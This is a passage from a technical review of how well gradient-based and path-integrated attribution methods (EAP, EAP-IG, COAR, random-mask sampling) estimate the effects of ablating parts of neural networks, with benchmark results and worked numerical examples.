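| Gradient norm | 77.68 | 28.31 | 10.00 |
| Weight norm × gradient norm | 92.36 | 90.28 | 10.00 |
| Integrated gradient norm | 93.01 | 91.90 | 77.20 |
| Integrated weight norm × gradient norm | 93.23 | 92.80 | 85.38 |

When 75% of the parameters are pruned, using path integration with the product of the two norms improves accuracy by less than a point. The gain is 2.5 points at 85%. At 90%, the classifier appears to perform at chance without integration but still work with it.

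However, the figures in the last column are doubtful. Both 77.2 and 85.38 also appear in the paper's comparison of fine-tuning schedules, as the accuracy with 90% removed after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. In that table, 77.2 is the result of fine-tuning after pruning, and 85.38 is the result of fine-tuning between deletions. One of the two tables must be mislabelled. If fine-tuning was used only with the integrated criteria, the 75-point gap is weak evidence about the effect of integration. The 85% column has no such overlap and is better evidence.

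Yvinec and colleagues also did not compare their method with pruning by measured effects, which would have been the most informative test. For a single neuron, one forward pass with the neuron removed gives the exact effect, which dozens of gradients along the path can only bound. Their results therefore show an advantage over local gradients, but not whether integrating along the path is the best way to get it.

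In 2022 the full method, with fine-tuning, compared well with other pruning techniques. It removed 51% of the parameters of ResNet-50, a larger classifier, with a loss of about 0.1 points on ImageNet. Feng and colleagues still summed unsigned path-integrated scores in 2026 for the image-restoration filters described earlier.

Even a clear win in pruning would be little evidence that the scores estimate individual effects well. A pruned network's accuracy depends only on which neurons were removed, so squaring every score or multiplying it by a thousand would not change the result. Neither would errors in the scores of neurons that were kept anyway. Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the loss that leave the top class the same. Testing the estimates themselves requires comparing the scores with measured ablation effects, and most of the work that does this comes from circuit finding.

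### EAP-IG

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, consists of attention heads and MLPs, which are small feed-forward networks. These heads and MLPs are called nodes, and each receives the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes. An edge is the contribution of one node to the input of a later node. GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a small set of edges that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task.

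Researchers usually define the task with pairs of clean and corrupted inputs. The clean input might begin "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", while the corrupted one begins "The key on the cabinet". Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to edges and takes the gradient on the clean input.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced that single gradient with an average and called the method EAP-IG. If x and x′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted inputs (the vectors that stand for their tokens inside the model), the score of the edge from u to v is

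(a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · (1/K) Σₖ ∂L/∂vᵢₙ, with the derivative taken at the input x′ + (k/K)(x − x′)

Here aᵤ and a′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the two inputs, vᵢₙ is the input of v, and k runs from 1 to K. With K = 1, the only point is the clean input, and the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues used K = 5. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the midpoint rule instead, which requires no extra computation.

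Unlike EAP, EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence as its loss, because the gradient is generally not zero on the blended inputs.

### Interpolating inputs or activations

EAP-IG blends the clean and corrupted inputs and runs the network on each blend to get the activations. Another method blends the activations directly, setting a node's output to values between its clean and corrupted ones. The two methods give different scores because an activation may not change linearly when the input does.

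Suppose a single node outputs the square of the input, and the loss is the square of the node's output. The clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0, so patching the node lowers the loss from 1 to 0. EAP takes the slope at the clean value, which is 2, and predicts a drop of 2. Averaging the slope over evenly spaced activations gives 1, the exact answer. Averaging it over evenly spaced inputs gives 2/3, because squaring pushes the activations towards zero, where the slope is lower. Interpolating inputs is much more accurate than EAP here, but more steps won't remove the remaining error.

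Interpolating inputs therefore doesn't guarantee completeness, even when one node carries the whole effect. Interpolating all the nodes of one layer together guarantees it, meaning that the scores of the edges leaving those nodes add up to the effect of patching the whole group. The toolkit paper *CircuitKIT* (2026) recommends EAP-IG as the default for circuit finding and describes it as complete, but that description fits activation interpolation, which the toolkit offers separately as a research method.

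Interpolating activations is more exact than interpolating inputs, but it takes more computation. When nodes feed into one another, interpolating them at the same time changes the values they pass on, so each layer needs its own set of runs. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of passes as about K for inputs and K times the number of layers for activations, where K is the number of interpolation steps. For GPT-2 small with five steps, that is roughly 5 passes for inputs and 60 for activations. Patching every edge directly would take more than 32,000.

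One shortcut is to interpolate all nodes at once, although they then interfere with each other. Hanna and colleagues found this shortcut in an existing circuit-finding library, and it did worse than EAP-IG on five of their six tasks. The slower layer-by-layer version did about as well as EAP-IG.

### Faithfulness against plain attribution patching

Hanna and colleagues built circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges in GPT-2 small from EAP scores, EAP-IG scores and exact activation patching. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, they replaced the values on every edge outside it with those from the corrupted input and measured how much of the model's performance remained, on a scale where 0 is the performance on corrupted inputs and 1 is that of the intact model.

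EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's throughout. The gap was about 0.1 for small circuits when the task was to predict a later year than the one in the prompt, and at least 0.2 at every size when it was to name the country of a capital city. The gap was largest on subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. This was partly because EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low, and the rest of the circuit was of little use without that edge.

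Neither EAP nor EAP-IG matched exact patching on every task. On indirect object identification (IOI), where the model must complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something, circuits from exact scores quickly passed 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6.

Hanna and colleagues tested whether EAP-IG's advantage comes from estimating patching effects more accurately than EAP, and found that its estimates were not consistently more accurate. The two methods' total errors differed very little relative to the size of the errors. EAP-IG's scores had a higher linear correlation with the exact scores, above 0.8 on every task, but EAP better reproduced the exact ranking across all edges. EAP-IG's ranking was better only among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

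The interpolation may also matter less than the name suggests. Three interpolation steps gave circuits about as faithful as fifty did. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging the gradients at only the clean and corrupted inputs, and EAP-IG did better than this two-point average only on subject-verb agreement. Most of the gain over EAP on these tasks therefore seems to come from evaluating the gradient somewhere other than the clean input. The two-point average is the trapezium rule with one step, which is exact if the gradient changes at a constant rate along the path but can be far off otherwise. For the loss D in the two-part network, the slope along the path is −4 at the ablated end and 0 at the intact end, so the rule gives a joint effect of 2 instead of 1.

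The results of the comparison between EAP and EAP-IG also held in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B. Exact patching was too slow to include for these models.

### The MIB benchmark

GPT-2 small is a weak model, and the six tasks were simple. Mueller and colleagues built MIB to compare methods on a wider range of models and tasks. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, synthetic multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every model can do every task, so there are eleven combinations, counting easy and hard science questions as separate tasks. Each example has a fixed corrupted version.

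The scoring doesn't depend on a single circuit size. Each method supplies circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, and the benchmark plots their faithfulness f against the fraction k of edges kept. Two areas summarise the curve:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

A high CPR means that the circuits perform the task well, while a low CMD means that they behave like the full model. CMD is therefore more relevant to what an ablation does. The two metrics can conflict, because a circuit that leaves out components that make the right answer less likely can outperform the full model, which raises CPR above 1 and makes CMD worse.

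Mueller and colleagues also trained a small transformer to implement a known circuit, which let them check directly whether the circuit's edges score higher than other edges. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random edge in the circuit outranks a random edge outside it.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 on IOI | CMD, Qwen on IOI | CMD, Qwen on multiple choice | Mean CMD, all 11 | Mean CPR, all 11 | AUROC, known circuit |
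|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Learned masks (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG with interpolated inputs first overall. It scores higher than EAP on CPR in all eleven combinations of model and task. Its lead on CMD is slight, with better results in four combinations, worse in three and equal in four. Most of its advantage in average CMD comes from Qwen on IOI, and without that combination the two methods are about equal. On the known circuit, EAP-IG with interpolated inputs does no better than EAP, while EAP-IG with interpolated activations does best of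 all.

The high CPR values also need careful interpretation. EAP-IG reaches 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2, meaning that its circuits' outputs favor the right answer on average about three times as strongly as the full model's do. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes the same pattern in MAttr, a more recent method whose high CPR came mostly from overshooting the full model. On CMD, MAttr did far worse than the paper's own method, which accounts for interactions between components.

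Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS) learns a mask for every edge instead of computing a score from gradients. It matched the integrated methods on IOI but did worse than them on multiple choice. Its CPR in the three combinations was 0.97, 0.98 and 1.17. UGS ran out of memory on the larger models, even with one example at a time on an 80-gigabyte processor.

It is surprising that exact patching did poorly, because EAP and EAP-IG are meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching takes more compute, so they ran it on fewer examples, and it measures each edge alone, while a circuit test ablates almost all the edges at once. The second reason may help explain why integrated scores do well. They divide up the effect of removing all the parts together, so they include some of the interactions between parts that solo effects leave out. EAP-IG blends the inputs, which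 changes all the activations together, so its averaged gradient picks up some of those interactions. If this is right, EAP-IG finds good circuits partly because it departs from the solo effects it is meant to estimate. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, though the method in *Slaying the Hydra* also did better than exact solo effects on one summary measure of faithfulness.

EAP-IG has since become a component of stronger systems. In a 2025 competition on the benchmark, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) combined three EAP-based methods with a learned edge mask that started from their scores. The combination beat EAP-IG and came first on both metrics. A second entry with the same main title, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), improved circuits by changing only how it selected edges after scoring them. It either kept edges whose scores stayed positive across resampled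 data or used integer programming to choose the best connected set.

A method can also rank attention heads well without integrating along a path. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses only gradients of the intact model, collected over paraphrases of each prompt, and looks for the directions that the paraphrases share. On GPT-2 small, its ranking of attention heads was comparable to EAP-IG's or better. For IOI, both methods' top ten heads were all among the 26 that earlier researchers had identified by hand. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients, without the search for shared directions, worked poorly. Combining gradients across inputs may therefore correct some of the same errors in a single gradient that integration does, at least for ranking.

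### Stability and specificity of the circuits

A faithful circuit is more useful if the method finds it again on similar data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B. They drew 100 random resamples of each dataset, ran EAP-IG on each and compared the circuits pairwise by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. The average was 0.56 for resampling and 0.80 for paraphrasing the prompts. They tentatively propose 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

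Some of the variation lies in the effects themselves. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching an edge typically varied between inputs by about half its mean, while plain EAP scores often varied by more than their mean. Méloux and colleagues did not repeat this edge-level comparison for EAP-IG, so it is unclear how much integration reduces the added noise.

The choice of variant affects which circuit is found as much as the data does. When seven versions of the EAP family were run on the instruction-tuned Llama model, on the task of predicting a later year, six gave circuits with nearly the same error, between 0.19 and 0.20. Yet the overlap with the most typical of the seven circuits was 0.42 for EAP, 0.57 for the standard version of EAP-IG and 0.10 for the version that interpolates activations. Circuits of 10 to 30 edges can evidently perform about equally well while sharing few edges,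 so good performance doesn't show that a particular set of edges is the right one.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether a task's circuit is specific to that task. They applied EAP-IG to five models and six tasks, took the top 10% of nodes for each example, and formed each task's circuit from nodes that appeared in at least half the examples. They then zero-ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on every task.

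With attention heads and whole MLPs as nodes, the circuits were consistent. In the median case, 88.6% of an example's circuit belonged to the task circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's. With individual MLP neurons as nodes, only 3.9% of an example's circuit recurred, but the difference in accuracy loss was 29.4 points.

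The lack of specificity at the coarser level may not be an error in the scores. Removing the high-scoring nodes usually did more harm than removing random nodes of the same types. Many of the high-scoring nodes are MLPs that every task seems to need, so even a perfect estimate of ablation effects would rank them highly.

Li and Subramani also ran relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that follows different propagation rules and needs only one backward pass. In circuits of heads and MLPs, changing the method made more difference than changing the task. The relevance patching and EAP-IG circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

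### Integrated gradients against measured ablations

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) report the most direct recent test of individual scores in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They studied how a model's reasoning about an ethical dilemma changes when a hint in the prompt says that the author of a story is in the wrong. They trained a small module to imitate the effect of adding or removing the hint by editing the model's internal state at each token. They then used integrated gradients, with 16 steps on a straight path from no edits to all of them, to divide the module's total effect among the tokens.

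The scores were checked by removing one edit at a time, leaving the others in place, and measuring the change in the output distribution. For each response, the check covered the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones. The median rank correlation between score and measured effect was 0.58 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.68 in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Ranking the edits by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53.

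The scores are therefore informative about the effects of single ablations, but they are a poor substitute for measuring them. Half the sample was chosen for its extreme scores, which tends to raise a correlation, so the correlation for a typical set of edits could be lower. More integration steps might not help much, because interactions between edits would make the scores differ from the effects of single edits even if the integral were exact. Im and colleagues did not compute ordinary gradient scores for the same edits, so we can't tell from their test how much integrating improves on ordinary gradients.

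## Measuring the loss along the path

Im and colleagues had to measure real ablations to find out how good their integrated scores were. Measuring the loss directly avoids the estimate and takes only forward passes. Setting the masks in S to 0 and computing L(0) − L(1) gives the ablation effect itself. Computing the loss at several mask values between 1 and 0 gives a curve that shows where on the path the loss changes.

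Lowering the masks by a small step, say from 1 to 0.99, and dividing the change in loss by the step only approximates the derivative at the intact network, so it fails in the same cases as a Taylor estimate. In the two-part network, D is still 0 at m = 0.99, so any prediction based on that run is also 0.

### Small steps and their errors

Estimates of this kind are known as finite differences. Suppose all the masks in S share the value m, and h is the size of the step. The three common formulas are

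Forward difference: [L(1 − h) − L(1)] / h

Central difference: [L(1 − h) − L(1 + h)] / 2h

Second difference: [L(1 + h) − 2L(1) + L(1 − h)] / h²

"Forward" here means towards ablation. The forward and central differences both approximate −dL/dm at the intact network, which is the first-order Taylor estimate of the effect. Half the second difference approximates the curvature term. The central and second differences need a run with the masks slightly above 1, which strengthens the parts.

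In the earlier example with a single weight w = 3, the loss is (3m − 2.5)². With h = 0.1, the losses at m = 0.9, 1 and 1.1 are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64. The forward difference is −2.1, while the correct slope is −3. Because the loss is quadratic, the central difference gives this slope exactly, and the second difference gives the exact second derivative, 18. But removing the weight changes the loss by 6, so the correct slope of −3 predicts the effect less well than the forward difference does. As h grows, the forward difference moves away from the slope and towards the effect, and at h = 1 it equals the effect, L(0) − L(1).

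The gap between −2.1 and −3 is truncation error, which comes from the higher-order terms that the formula omits. Truncation error shrinks in proportion to h for the forward difference and to h² for the other two. Rounding error, however, grows as h shrinks. A computer stores a limited number of digits, and if L(1) and L(1 − h) match in nearly all of them, their difference is mostly rounding error, which dividing by h or h² then magnifies.

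Mikulski and Uhl (2026), in *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, write the total error of a central formula for the k-th derivative as

E(h) ≈ a·h² + b·ε/hᵏ

Here ε is the machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next larger number that the format can store. The factor a depends on higher derivatives of the function, and b depends on the function's size. The error is large when the step is very small or very large, and the best step is proportional to ε^(1/(k+2)). For the forward difference, the same reasoning gives ε^(1/2). The table shows these powers of ε, which indicate only the order of magnitude of the best step because it also depends on a and b.

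| Number format | Machine epsilon | Forward difference | Central difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 32-bit | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 16-bit (float16) | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 16-bit (BFloat16) | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In BFloat16, a format that many language models use, the best step for a second difference is nearly a third of the way to full ablation, so the measurement is hardly local. Very small steps can be lost to rounding. The largest BFloat16 number below 1 is about 0.996, so a mask of 0.999 rounds to 1 and the measured change is exactly zero. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) describes the same problem in training, where rounding to the nearest number discards weight updates that are small relative to the weights.

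There is often still a usable step size. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) compared finite differences with derivatives from backpropagation in GPT2-Large, running in BFloat16, and found good agreement at intermediate step sizes. It recommends choosing the step size on the exact model being used. Mikulski and Uhl automate the choice by trying, for example, 50 candidate steps and keeping the one closest to the derivative from automatic differentiation. In an ablation study, however, the backward pass needed for that check already gives the slope for every mask, while finite differences need a separate run for each. Finite differences are more useful when backpropagation isn't available, or for measuring the curvature along one joint path, which takes only two runs besides the intact one.

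Rounding matters less for a full ablation, because there is no small step to divide by. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) removed three neurons from Qwen2.5-0.5B, and perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) rose from 18 to 1.73 million in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. But effects that large are rare. A loss of 3 stored in BFloat16 can change only in steps of about 0.016, which would hide the effect of most single neurons.

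### What a curve shows

Lowering both masks together in the two-part network gives these losses:

| m₁ = m₂ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The loss stays at 0 until m falls to 0.5, then rises more and more steeply. The changes between neighbouring points are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.75. They add up to exactly 1, as they would with any number of points, whereas numerical integration of the gradient usually only approximates the total. But each loss is measured on the whole network, so the curve doesn't divide the effect between the two parts. The curve also depends on the path, since lowering either mask alone leaves the loss at 0.

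Similar plateaus occur in language models. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) studied the residual stream, the running sum of the outputs of a model's layers. It moved this state gradually from its value on one prompt to its value on another and measured how the output changed. The output barely changed within a region, but a small movement at the boundary between regions could change it a great deal. Untrained models had no regions, and the boundaries grew sharper with training and model size. A path between two prompts typically crossed one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of gates inside the network switched sign along the way, so many gates can switch without much change in the output.

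*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that plateaus are wider along some directions of change than others, and more pronounced when more layers lie between the change and the place of measurement. Taylor estimates may therefore be especially likely to underestimate the effects of ablating parts in early layers. Neither paper tested this, because neither ablated a part. One moved between real activations, and the other rotated the state while keeping its length fixed.

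Thresholds also appear when whole parts are removed one after another. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* identified four critical neurons in each of two Llama models and measured each model's perplexity for all 15 ways of removing one or more of them.

| Neurons removed | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
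| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

For the smaller model, adding up the effects of removing each of the four parts alone predicts a rise in perplexity of 1.6, but removing all four together raises it by 1.6 million. This is a four-part version of the two-part example, in a real model. Gradients did no better at finding such sets. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, removing up to 1,000 neurons with the largest gradients raised perplexity only modestly, while removing a few critical neurons caused a collapse.

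Single removals can look harmless when other parts of the network compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) removed attention layers from a language model and found that heads in a later attention layer increased their effect, partly restoring the output, even though the model's training had never included random removals. The measured effect of the removal correctly describes the ablated network, but it understates what the layer contributes when the network is intact.

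Other curves are steep at the start and flatten later. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites an experiment by Lindsey on latents, the features that a sparse autoencoder (a small network trained to split activations into simpler pieces) finds in a model. Weakening a latent changed the output almost as much as removing it. Removing it had a significantly larger effect than doubling it, so a central difference with a large step would average two quite different changes.

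A curve can also change direction, as in the single-weight example, and must do so whenever its slope at the intact network has the opposite sign to the full effect. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports such a reversal in π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. When the direction in an instruction was changed, attribution patching predicted a positive effect, the largest for any type of change, but activation patching measured a negative one. Across the model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

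### Attribution patching on the docstring task

In 2023, Syed and colleagues used both curves and full measurements to check attribution patching. They tested it on a transformer completing the docstring, or documentation, of a Python function. The model was small enough that they could patch every edge and compare the result with the attribution score.

Attribution scores agreed only weakly with the measured effects (R² = 0.27), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. Syed and colleagues concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. However, the slope of an ordinary regression line equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is 0.52, so the ratio is about 1.02, and the two sets of scores are almost equally spread out. Unsystematic errors alone would produce a slope near one half, so the slope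 doesn't show that the typical edge gets twice its true score.

The curves are the better evidence of overshooting. For the edge with the highest attribution score, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value and recorded the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers. The gap increased slightly overall, rising quickly at first and then levelling off. The linear estimate extrapolates the initial slope, so it predicted too large an increase. Two other outliers behaved the same way.

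All three edges start at the model's embeddings. Syed and colleagues suggest that the weighted averages of two tokens' embeddings used partway along the path are abnormal inputs, which bend the curve in a way that does not occur for edges between later components. The curve describes partly ablated networks accurately, but those networks may behave in ways that neither the intact nor the fully ablated network does.

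Attribution patching nevertheless ranked edges well. Syed and colleagues tested how well its scores recovered circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand, and compared it with ACDC, which patches edges in turn and discards those that make little difference. Attribution patching ranked edges best overall on two of three tasks, and a version of ACDC did better on the third.

The ranking can be good despite the weak correlation for several reasons. As in pruning, only the order of the scores matters. Edges in the circuit also tended to have scores much further from zero than other edges. On indirect object identification, only six edges outside the circuit had scores beyond ±0.25, so even large errors in the scores seldom moved an unimportant edge past an important one. Finally, the ranking was judged against a circuit drawn up by people, which need not match the order of the measured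 effects.

Errors matter more near the cutoff. Zhang and Wang ranked attention heads by attribution patching and by measured effect, then compared the rankings. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, so about 68% to 86% of pairs were in the same order in both. On GPT-2, attribution patching recovered 95% of the 20 heads with the largest measured effects. One head it missed ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

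A practical compromise is to screen with estimates and make the final choice by measurement. On the docstring task, running attribution patching and then ACDC on the remaining edges identified the circuit better than attribution patching alone.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose there are C parts, k points on each path besides the intact one, and N inputs. Measuring a separate curve for every part takes

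N(Ck + 1) forward passes

where the 1 stands for the intact run, which all parts share. Measuring only full ablations means k = 1. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, four points and 100 inputs take 13 million forward passes. Attribution patching takes 200 forward and 100 backward passes for the same inputs. Caching helps somewhat, since ablating an activation in one layer leaves all earlier layers unchanged. If the parts are spread evenly over the layers, this saves about half the computation.

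For single parts, direct measurement still takes much less computation than integration. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrating along a separate path for each of the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, with ten steps, would take about 25 GPU-days per task. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, patching each head directly would take about a thirtieth of that time, or less than one GPU-day. More steps didn't always make the integral more accurate. On indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, the error for the most influential heads was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35.

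The number of inputs matters because the loss varies from one input to the next, often by far more than an ablation changes it. Using the same inputs before and after ablation removes most of this variation. If the losses have standard deviations σ₁ before and σ₀ after, with correlation ρ between them, the variance of the estimated average effect is

(σ₀² + σ₁² − 2ρσ₀σ₁) / N

With separate inputs for the two networks, the last term in the bracket disappears. Suppose both standard deviations are 1, the correlation is 0.99 and the true effect is 0.02. A standard error of 0.005 then requires 800 inputs if the networks share them, but 80,000 per network if they don't. Sharing inputs helps less with drastic ablations, because the losses on individual inputs are then less correlated with the original ones.

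Replacing an activation with its value on a randomly chosen input adds another source of variation. *The Hydra Effect* found that the measured effect varied considerably between replacements, so each estimate needed a reasonably large sample.

Measuring combinations is much harder. GPT-2 small has 528 million pairs of edges, so measuring each pair once on a single input would take six days at 1,000 forward passes per second. Its 144 attention heads form only 10,296 pairs, which is manageable, but they have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. The complete table for four critical neurons was feasible only because an earlier search had narrowed the candidates to those four.

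When only a few components can be measured, those measurements can also correct the estimates for the rest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) builds on the finding that attribution errors follow patterns. In its GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and on a single prompt the errors of many components had the same sign. The method measures a small sample of components with both high and low scores, then adds the median error to the estimate of every unmeasured component. It uses the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

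With 256 measurements per layer on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time on the largest estimates alone. The gains were larger for averages over many prompts, because each component tends to have a similar error on every prompt of a task. On factual recall, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79%. Using those measurements directly as the average effects was 6 to 15 times worse. The corrections apply to the effects of single components, so they can't show what happens when several are removed together.

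### Fitting a linear model to random joint ablations

If nobody can measure all subsets, a random sample of them may be enough to predict the rest. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, do this with a method called COAR, short for component attribution via regression. For a given input, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random subset containing a fixed fraction of the parts, such as 5%, and set their weights to zero.
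2. Run the network and record the output. For classifiers, this is the margin by which the correct class beats the best wrong one.
3. Repeat many thousands of times with new subsets.
4. Fit a linear model, f ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ, by least squares, where mᵢ is 0 if part i was removed and 1 if it was not.

The coefficient wᵢ estimates how much the output drops when part i is removed, averaged over networks in which about 5% of the other parts, chosen at random, are also missing. This differs from the effect of removing the part from an intact network. The same ablated networks can be used for all inputs, but each input needs its own forward passes and its own fit.

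Shah and colleagues tested the fitted models on new random subsets of the same size as those used for fitting. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual outputs.

| Network and data | Parts | Share removed | Ablations measured | Correlation on new ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
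| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 blocks of weight vectors | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

All subsets in a test have the same size, so differences in the number of missing parts can't produce these correlations. A correlation of 0.65 accounts for 42% of the variance, and one of 0.85 for 72%, so much remains unexplained.

On ResNet-50, summing the exact effects of single removals gave a correlation of only 0.34, about half of COAR's, because these effects leave out interactions. First-order Taylor scores and two scores derived from integrated gradients did worse. However, the integrated-gradients scores come from integrating over inputs or activations instead of ablated weights, so their results are weak evidence against integrating along the ablation path.

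COAR can need fewer runs than single ablations. On ResNet-50, single ablations take 22,720 runs, and COAR still beat them with 20,000 samples per input, a fifth of its full sample. On CIFAR-10, cutting the sample to a fifth lowered the correlation only from about 0.70 to 0.65.

The scores are also good enough to guide deliberate changes to a model. Shah and colleagues removed eight of the 22,720 filters in ResNet-50, which lowered its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% but preserved its overall accuracy.

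The fit is most accurate for ablations like the ones it was trained on. In ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the share of removed filters rose from 10% to 15%. Training on larger subsets improves predictions for large ablations but worsens them for small ones. Removing larger subsets can also damage the network so badly that its behaviour barely resembles the original's.

A variant halves the activations of the chosen parts (m = 0.5) instead of setting them to zero. On ResNet-18, its correlations were above 0.75 for most subset sizes between 1% and 40% of the filters. Its scores closely resembled those from full removal and also predicted the results of full removal. For that network, halving the activations seems to act much like a weaker form of removing them.

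This breaks down in the two-part network. At m₁ = m₂ = 0.5 the parts can still produce the full output together, so D is 0 in every run of the halving variant, and every score is therefore 0. Complete removals reveal the joint effect, but a linear model can't represent it, because two fixed scores that are each 0 can't add up to 1.

If the sampling removes each part independently with probability p, the best linear fit predicts a loss of 2p − p² when both parts are gone. That is 0.75 for p = 0.5 but only about 0.10 for p = 0.05, because only one sample in 400 then removes both. Shah and colleagues suggest decision trees or kernel methods as more flexible replacements for the linear model, but these could represent the interaction only if it occurs in the sample. If harm occurs only when four particular neurons are all gone, removing 2.5% of the parts at random would remove all four about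 once in 2.6 million runs.

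## Random masks in stochastic parameter decomposition

COAR records one number, the output, from each randomly ablated network. A backward pass through the same run would also give the slope of the loss with respect to every mask. If the masks take random values between 0 and 1, rather than only 0 or 1, averaging these slopes gives ablation effects.

Li and Janson (2024) used this fact in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* to build Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS), the learned-mask method in the MIB comparison above. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) uses random masks for a harder problem, where training must find the parts as well as test them.

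### A path integral from one random point

Draw one part's mask U uniformly between 0 and 1 and hold the other masks fixed. The expected slope at that random point is the integral of the slope over the path:

E[∂L/∂m at m = U] = ∫₀¹ (∂L/∂m) dm = L(1) − L(0) = −Δ

The negative of the slope at one random mask is therefore an unbiased estimate of the ablation effect. This is the path-integrated gradient computed at a single random point instead of k evenly spaced ones. The equation holds for any values of the other masks, so if those are random too, the negative of the average slope gives the part's ablation effect averaged over those values.

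A single draw gives a noisy estimate. For the saturated function 1 − e^(−5m), the slope at a random m ranges from 0.034 to 5, with a mean of 0.993 and a standard deviation of 1.23. Averaging a hundred draws reduces the standard error to 0.12, while the midpoint rule gives 0.953 with only five points, an error of 0.04. Random draws are therefore a poor way to measure one effect once, but they suit training, which takes thousands of steps anyway and can average the noise over them.

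In the two-part network, suppose that m₁ is uniform and that part 2 is intact half the time and absent the other half. Removing part 1 doesn't change the loss D when part 2 is intact, and raises it by 1 when part 2 is absent. The average effect is therefore 0.5, and the average slope gives exactly this value.

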